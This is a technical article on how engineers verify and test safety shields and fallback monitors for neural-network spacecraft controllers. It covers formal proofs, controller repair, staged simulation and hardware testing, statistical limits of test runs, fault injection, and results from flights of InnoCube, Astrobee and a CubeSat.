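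When the aircraft's automatic software fails, the simpler mode relies on a highly trained pilot. An inspector spacecraft can't count on one, especially when it is out of radio contact, so its designers also have to build and verify an automatic fallback. ASTM International, a standards body, has since published a standard practice for run time assurance in aircraft. Spacecraft software comes under different rules, such as NASA's software engineering requirements and the European ECSS standards, so an argument that satisfies an aviation regulator may not be enough for a space agency.

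### Verifying or repairing the network instead

Engineers could instead try to prove that the network is safe without a shield. *Formally Verifying Deep Reinforcement Learning Controllers with Lyapunov Barrier Certificates* (Mandal, Amir and colleagues, 2024) does this for docking in two dimensions. The spacecraft has the same mass, thrust and speed limit as the inspector in the running example. Its controller is a small network with two hidden layers of 20 nodes.

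The researchers trained a second network, the certificate, to score every state. Starting states must score below a threshold and unsafe states above it. From any state below the threshold, each command must lower the score by at least a fixed amount until the spacecraft docks. If these conditions hold, the spacecraft can never reach an unsafe state, and it must eventually dock because the score can't fall forever. A verification program searched for states that broke the conditions, and the researchers retrained both networks on states near each one it found until none were left.

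Unlike a shield's proof, this proof shows that the spacecraft will finish its task, but only from a very small area. A single certificate worked only for starting positions within 3 m of the target along each axis. Mandal and colleagues extended this to 11 m by chaining five certificates, which took about 5.7 hours of computing. The inspector's work area reaches 1,000 m in every direction, so in two dimensions the verified square would cover less than a five-thousandth of it.

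Ordinary testing of the same kind of network gave erratic results. The researchers trained networks of several sizes and flew each one 4,000 times in simulation. All but the smallest docked almost every time, so the docking rate alone did not reveal how much they differed in safety. A network with 16 nodes in each of its two layers obeyed the safety rule in 30 per cent of flights, one with 32 nodes in 5 per cent, and one with 64 nodes in all of them.

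Reachability analysis, which calculates every state the spacecraft could reach, did worse on the docking problem. *Safe and Reliable Training of Learning-Based Aerospace Controllers* (2024) reports that it produced no formal guarantee. Hobbs and colleagues, whose programme worked with Stanford researchers on proofs for this problem, call the method state of the art but say it works only for controllers with few inputs and outputs and for fairly simple motion. In September 2026, Akinwande, Kochenderfer and Barrett published *Closing the Loop*, which presents a faster method that analyses the network and the vehicle's motion together. They still describe the main obstacle as the limited size of the problems such tools can handle.

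If a proof fails, engineers may be able to repair the controller. Kresse, Vertovec and colleagues (2026), in *Verification-Guided Safety-Repair of Learned Controllers*, describe one way to do this. Their controllers divide the possible states into a large but finite number of cells and give one command for each cell. The repair program works as follows:

1. It calculates every state the vehicle could reach and looks for a cell whose command leads to danger.
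2. It searches for a different command that would keep the vehicle safe from there.
3. If there isn't one, the mistake happened earlier, so it goes back a step and searches again.
4. It changes only the cells that need new commands, and then repeats the whole check.

The program repaired and certified all three docking controllers that the researchers tried. The one that had behaved worst needed changes to 3,309 cells, fewer than one in 100,000. The program also had to change 39 cells to certify a car controller that had made no mistakes in 1,000 simulated drives. Those changes may have fixed rare errors that the simulations missed, or they may have been necessary only because the analysis was cautious.

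The method works only with this special type of controller, and Kresse and colleagues tested it on problems with few state variables. On one set of starting states for cruise control, repair took an average of 163 seconds when the program was given only the collision states, and 3 seconds when it was also given every state from which a collision was unavoidable. Those are the states outside the largest possible safe set, which suggests that a team that has worked out a good safe set for a shield has already done much of the preparation for repair.

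Shielding makes the mathematics easier. The train proof takes four lines of algebra and covers every possible driver, while a proof about a network covers only that network and must be redone after retraining. But both approaches need about the same work to provide an accurate model of the motion, correct code, a processor that finishes on time and protection from radiation. For a small spacecraft, this may take more work than the proof.

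A designer can also use both a repaired network and a shield. The repaired network would issue fewer dangerous commands, so the shield would interrupt the inspection less often. The shield would still protect the inspector in states that the network's proof didn't cover, such as a starting position 12 m from the target instead of 11 m.

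## Testing the shield on the ground and in orbit

A proof applies to a model of the spacecraft, so engineers also have to test whether the real sensors, thrusters and software behave like the model. They start with simulations that they can repeat thousands of times, then gradually replace the simulated parts with real ones, and finally test the whole spacecraft in flight.

These tests should run in a closed loop, so that each command changes what the software receives next. If engineers instead feed the shield a recording of an earlier approach, the recorded data stays the same even when the shield brakes, so the test shows that the software runs but not that the braking works. Hobbs and colleagues say in their 2026 paper on testing that traditional spacecraft tests often have this weakness.

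### From simple simulation to orbit

Hobbs and colleagues set out six stages. The last column of the table suggests when a team testing a shield should stop and fix a problem before continuing.

| Stage | What is real | Faults it can reveal | Stop if |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simple simulation | Nothing | Wrong signs, conflicting constraints, a fallback that fails from a permitted state | Any run breaks a hard constraint |
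| Detailed simulation | Nothing, but the model includes noise, thruster limits and other subsystems | Chattering, margins that are too small | Any error exceeds its allowance in the margin budget |
| Flight processor in the loop | The processor and its software | Late commands, mismatched units or message formats | The shield misses a deadline, or its commands differ from the simulated shield's for no known reason |
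| Hardware in the loop | Also the control board and some sensors or actuators | Actuators that respond late, wiring and interface errors | An injected fault gets past the shield |
| Moving test rig | Also physical motion, often scaled down | Glare, lost targets, noise missing from the model | The shield doesn't notice that navigation has failed |
| Orbit | Everything | Whatever the earlier stages left out | The flight departs from the prediction by more than the margins allow |

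When a later stage reveals a fault, the team should correct the simulation as well as the software, then repeat the earlier stages. Otherwise the next version may pass the simulations with the same fault.

Moving rigs include air bearings, granite tables, robotic arms and drones. In the laboratory that Hobbs and colleagues describe in their STARS paper, drones fly along the paths of simulated satellites. The scale of a rig limits what it can test. If 1 m in the laboratory represents 1,000 m in space, the inspector's 10 m keep-out radius shrinks to 1 cm, and a drone that is 1 cm out of place represents an error of 10 m. This is a severe test of how well the software handles noise, but testing the last few metres of an approach requires a rig closer to full size.

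### A neural network that points a CubeSat

In October, Hobbs and colleagues, most of them at the Aerospace Corporation, reported taking a neural network through most of these stages and into orbit. The network chose where to point a sensor on a 6U CubeSat, which is about the size of a shoebox, and the attitude control system turned the satellite. The sensor had to point within 30 degrees of a specified direction in the Hill frame and at least 45 degrees away from the Sun.

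Before the flight, the team ran thousands of simple simulations, ten tests with the flight processor and eight with hardware. The processor tests revealed that the network was sending new directions too often for the satellite to settle between turns, and that the software was calculating some pointing commands incorrectly. The paper doesn't list any faults that only the hardware tests found. The team skipped the moving rig because the network didn't use a camera.

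In orbit, the network kept the sensor out of the forbidden zone around the Sun. As the Sun approached the target direction, the network turned the sensor away, and after about 1,250 seconds it was more than 30 degrees off target. The ground tests matched the satellite's orientation to within 5 degrees most of the time, with the largest differences just after big turns. For this comparison, the team reran the ground tests with the flight's actual starting conditions, so the match shows that the models were accurate, but not that the team could have predicted the flight.

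The team also tested BetterNet, a watchdog that uses activity inside the network to predict the probability that the network will meet its requirements. It is a statistical model fitted to simulated flights. The predicted probability began to fall at about 900 seconds, roughly 350 seconds before the pointing failed.

This warning time is useful, but the failure was easy to predict. If the Sun is within 15 degrees of the chosen direction, every direction within 30 degrees of the target is also less than 45 degrees from the Sun. No controller can then meet both requirements, so giving up the pointing was the right choice. Engineers can calculate the Sun's position in advance, so a simple formula might have given the same warning. A failure that the geometry doesn't explain would be a harder test. One event also isn't enough to measure how often the watchdog raises false alarms.

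The paper leaves the shield's own performance to future work. According to AFRL's announcement of what appears to be the same flight, the watchdog and the shield ran in shadow mode, so neither could intervene. Engineers can use shadow mode to safely identify when the shield would have intervened needlessly, but they can't tell whether the satellite would have recovered from an override, because the satellite keeps following the network's commands.

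### What a run of successes proves

Suppose each test run has the same probability $p$ of failing, independently of the others. The probability that $N$ runs all succeed is $(1-p)^N$. Setting this to 5 per cent gives the highest failure rate that the results leave plausible at 95 per cent confidence:

$$p_{\max} = 1 - 0.05^{1/N} \approx \frac{3}{N} \text{ for large } N.$$

| Runs, all successful | The failure rate could still be |
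|---|---|
| 1 | 95% |
| 8 | 31% |
| 2,000 | 0.15% |
| 3 million | 0.0001%, or one in a million |

Pilone and Bucchioni give the 0.15 per cent bound for their 2,000 shielded inspections, none of which entered the keep-out zone. They would have needed about 3 million runs to support a claim of one failure in a million. At one second per simulation, these would take 35 days on one processor core, or about eight hours on a hundred. Hardware tests run in real time, so 3 million tests of 500 seconds each would take 47 years on one rig.

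If one run fails, the total number of runs needed for the same claim rises to about 4.7 million. If the engineers then change the shield to fix the failure, they should start counting again, because the earlier runs tested a different shield.

The bound also applies only to the conditions that the runs sampled. Two thousand approaches with healthy thrusters don't measure the failure rate for an approach with a broken one. Random runs can miss rare problems. If the shield fails from one starting state in 100,000, there is only a 2 per cent chance that 2,000 random runs will include such a state, but a faulty primary controller might steer the spacecraft towards one every time.

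Testers therefore also search for failures deliberately. *Adaptive stress testing* looks for the most likely sequence of disturbances that leads to a failure. *Validation of Image-Based Neural Network Controllers through Adaptive Stress Testing* (Julian, Lee and Kochenderfer, 2020) applied it to a simulated aircraft that a neural network steered along a taxiway using camera images. The search found failures that required more likely disturbances than those found by the baseline methods. Hobbs and colleagues tested their simple model with both adaptive stress testing and combinatorial testing, which systematically tries combinations of conditions.

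For the inspector, the search could work as follows:

1. A program chooses the primary controller's commands, along with errors in navigation, thrust and timing that stay within the margin budget.
2. It simulates the approach and records the smallest distance to the keep-out boundary.
3. It changes its choices to make that distance smaller, favouring errors that are likely in flight.

If the shield's proof and code are correct, the program should never get the inspector across the boundary. A single crossing means the proof, the code or the simulator is wrong. But if the search finds no crossing, it may have missed one, and its runs can't go into the formula above because they aren't a random sample. Only a proof covers every state in the model, which is why a one-in-a-million claim usually needs all three kinds of evidence.

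### What to measure

Testers need to measure how the shield behaves as well as whether the inspector stayed safe, because a shield that never lets the inspector move would pass every safety test.

| Measure | How to obtain it | What a bad result suggests |
|---|---|---|
| Missed violations | Check the constraints against the true state, not the shield's estimate | Margins that are too small, or a wrong formula |
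| Needless interventions | Count overrides of commands that would have left a safe way out | A weak fallback, or margins that are too large |
| Time in fallback | Record how long the fallback is in control | A poor primary controller, or a latch that is slow to release |
| Smallest margin | Record the closest approach to each limit in every run | Successes that were nearly failures |
| Unsolved optimisations | Count solver errors and timeouts, and log what the thrusters received | Conflicting constraints, or a state outside the safe set |
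| Recovery after an override | Time how long the primary controller takes to resume useful work | Chattering, or a network in unfamiliar states |

Needless interventions are the hardest to count, because nobody knows for certain what would have happened without them. In simulation, engineers can return to the moment of the override, apply the original command and search for any manoeuvre that would still have kept the inspector safe. If they find one, the override was unnecessary, even if the shield's own fallback would have failed after that command.

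Aircraft testers check for needless interventions by deliberately flying close to the limit. The F-35 fighter has a system that takes control to keep it from hitting the ground. *AFRL researcher impacts community with runtime assurance* (Castrejon, 2023) describes a low-level test flight over West Virginia that checked for false warnings. The equivalent test for the inspector would be a series of normal approaches just below the speed limit.

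The results also depend on the primary controller. *Safety-Guaranteed Imitation Learning from Nonlinear Model Predictive Control* (2026) tested a barrier filter with a simple controller that had no information about the keep-out zone. The spacecraft stayed safe, but the filter made large corrections and the thrusters chattered as the spacecraft moved along the boundary. A network trained with the safety rules in its objective needed smaller corrections over 50 simulated runs. Testers should therefore record both the number and size of corrections, and repeat the measurements after replacing the network.

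### Injecting faults into the shield

The shield's proof already allows for any command from the primary controller, so the most informative faults are those in the trusted core. Each test needs an expected response that engineers write down beforehand:

- **Freeze the position estimate, or add DART's velocity error of 0.6 m/s.** The consistency check should detect the mismatch and start a retreat.
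- **Delay the shield past its deadline.** The fallback's command should reach the thrusters on time.
- **Make the solver return an error or an unsafe command.** The shield should reject the result and use the fallback.
- **Change the stored keep-out radius from 10 m to 2.5 m.** The shield should find that its copies of the setting disagree.
- **Restart the shield's processor while the inspector is braking.** The backup processor, if there is one, should finish the manoeuvre.
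- **Send thruster commands by every route that avoids the shield.** No valve should open.

Engineers should inject these faults when the inspector is close to the edge of the safe set, since a fault that is harmless at 500 m may cause a collision at 12 m. They should also test faults in pairs, because one failure can use up the margin meant for another. Hobbs and colleagues say hardware tests could include faulty sensors and actuators, but they haven't done this yet.

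Flight data can suggest faults that engineers wouldn't think of. *LeLaR* (Djebko, Baumann and colleagues, 2025) describes a flight test of a neural network that controlled the orientation of InnoCube, a 4.2 kg satellite. After switching on, each reaction wheel took a different, unpredictable time to respond, up to about 20 seconds. A wheel's measured speed also once jumped by about 185 rpm, although the satellite's motion showed no real change. The simulation included neither problem.

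The inspector's margin budget allows one second for a late response. If its thrusters took 20 seconds to respond, an inspector within about 5 m of the keep-out boundary and approaching at the speed limit would cross it. A false speed reading could instead shut the controller down unnecessarily. InnoCube's limit for one wheel was 700 rpm, so a false jump of 185 rpm at a true speed of 550 rpm would put the reading over the limit. *Foundation Models for Autonomous Space Robotics* (2026) notes that comparing commands, wheel speeds and orientation distinguished the delays from the false readings, so a test log should include all three.

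### What protected the learned controllers that have flown

InnoCube's network first flew on 30 October 2025. It commanded the wheels once per second, while a separate monitor called the Safety Cage checked wheel speeds, rotation rates and other data. If the satellite broke a limit, such as a rotation rate of 20 degrees per second, the monitor would turn the network off and send no further commands. The wheels would lose power after a set time, and an operator would have to reset the system. The team also limited each experiment to 15 minutes.

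Doing nothing is a good fallback for InnoCube because its solar panels collect enough power even while it tumbles, but it would be a poor fallback for an inspection spacecraft on a collision course. The monitor never had to intervene during the flights, so they are evidence that the network worked, but not that the Safety Cage would have stopped a bad network.

In six repeated turns, the satellite took 44 to 96 seconds to settle in orbit, compared with 36 to 38 seconds in simulation. Once settled, it pointed about as accurately as it had in simulation. A shield that relied on the simulator to predict each turn would have needed a large margin for the extra settling time.

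Astrobee is a cube-shaped robot, about 30 cm across, that flies inside the International Space Station. On 27 May 2025, a neural network replaced its normal controller for about seven minutes and eight manoeuvres, as Chapin, Stewart and colleagues (2025) report in *Autonomous Planning In-space Assembly Reinforcement-learning free-flYer (APIARY) International Space Station Astrobee Testing*. During the first docking attempt, the robot's position error exceeded a preset threshold, so the software automatically switched to the fallback, the normal controller, which held the robot in place. An operator then started a second attempt, and the robot docked.

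*Crossing the Sim2Real Gap Between Simulation and Ground Testing to Space Deployment* (Stewart, Chapin and colleagues, 2025) reports that the network completed 92 per cent of its simulated manoeuvres. At that rate, the chance of at least one failure in eight manoeuvres is about one in two, so a failure was not surprising. The team had also tested the network on an identical robot floating on a granite table. This test confirmed that the network fitted on the flight computer and could cope with the extra mass of a robotic arm, but the table allowed movement in only two directions and rotation about one axis.

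The switch worked, but it reacted to an error that had already happened. A shield would have checked beforehand that the fallback would still work. Chapin and colleagues suspect that the robot's position estimate caused the failure, and the normal controller uses that estimate too. With a larger error, that controller might have held the robot in the wrong place or driven it into a wall.

In an earlier Astrobee experiment, in February 2025, a network only supplied starting guesses to the program that planned the robot's path. *Deep Learning Warm Starts for Trajectory Optimization on the International Space Station* (2025) reports that this cut planning iterations by 50 to 60 per cent in the harder cases. The conventional program still had to find the path, so a bad guess would mainly have increased computing time.

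None of these flights tested a shield that had to keep a free-flying spacecraft from hitting another. It would be safer to start by giving the inspector's shield an imaginary target in empty space. Engineers could command full thrust towards it, see whether the shield intervened in time, and measure how the primary controller recovered. Castrejon describes a similar precaution for test aircraft, in which a monitor confines experimental software to a reduced range of flight conditions and hands control to a human pilot if the aircraft leaves that range.

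Testing the sensors that measure distance to a target requires a real target, not an imaginary one. The inspector could start on a large parking ellipse around the target, where it would not hit it even if the shield failed, and move closer only after its measured errors had stayed within the margin budget.
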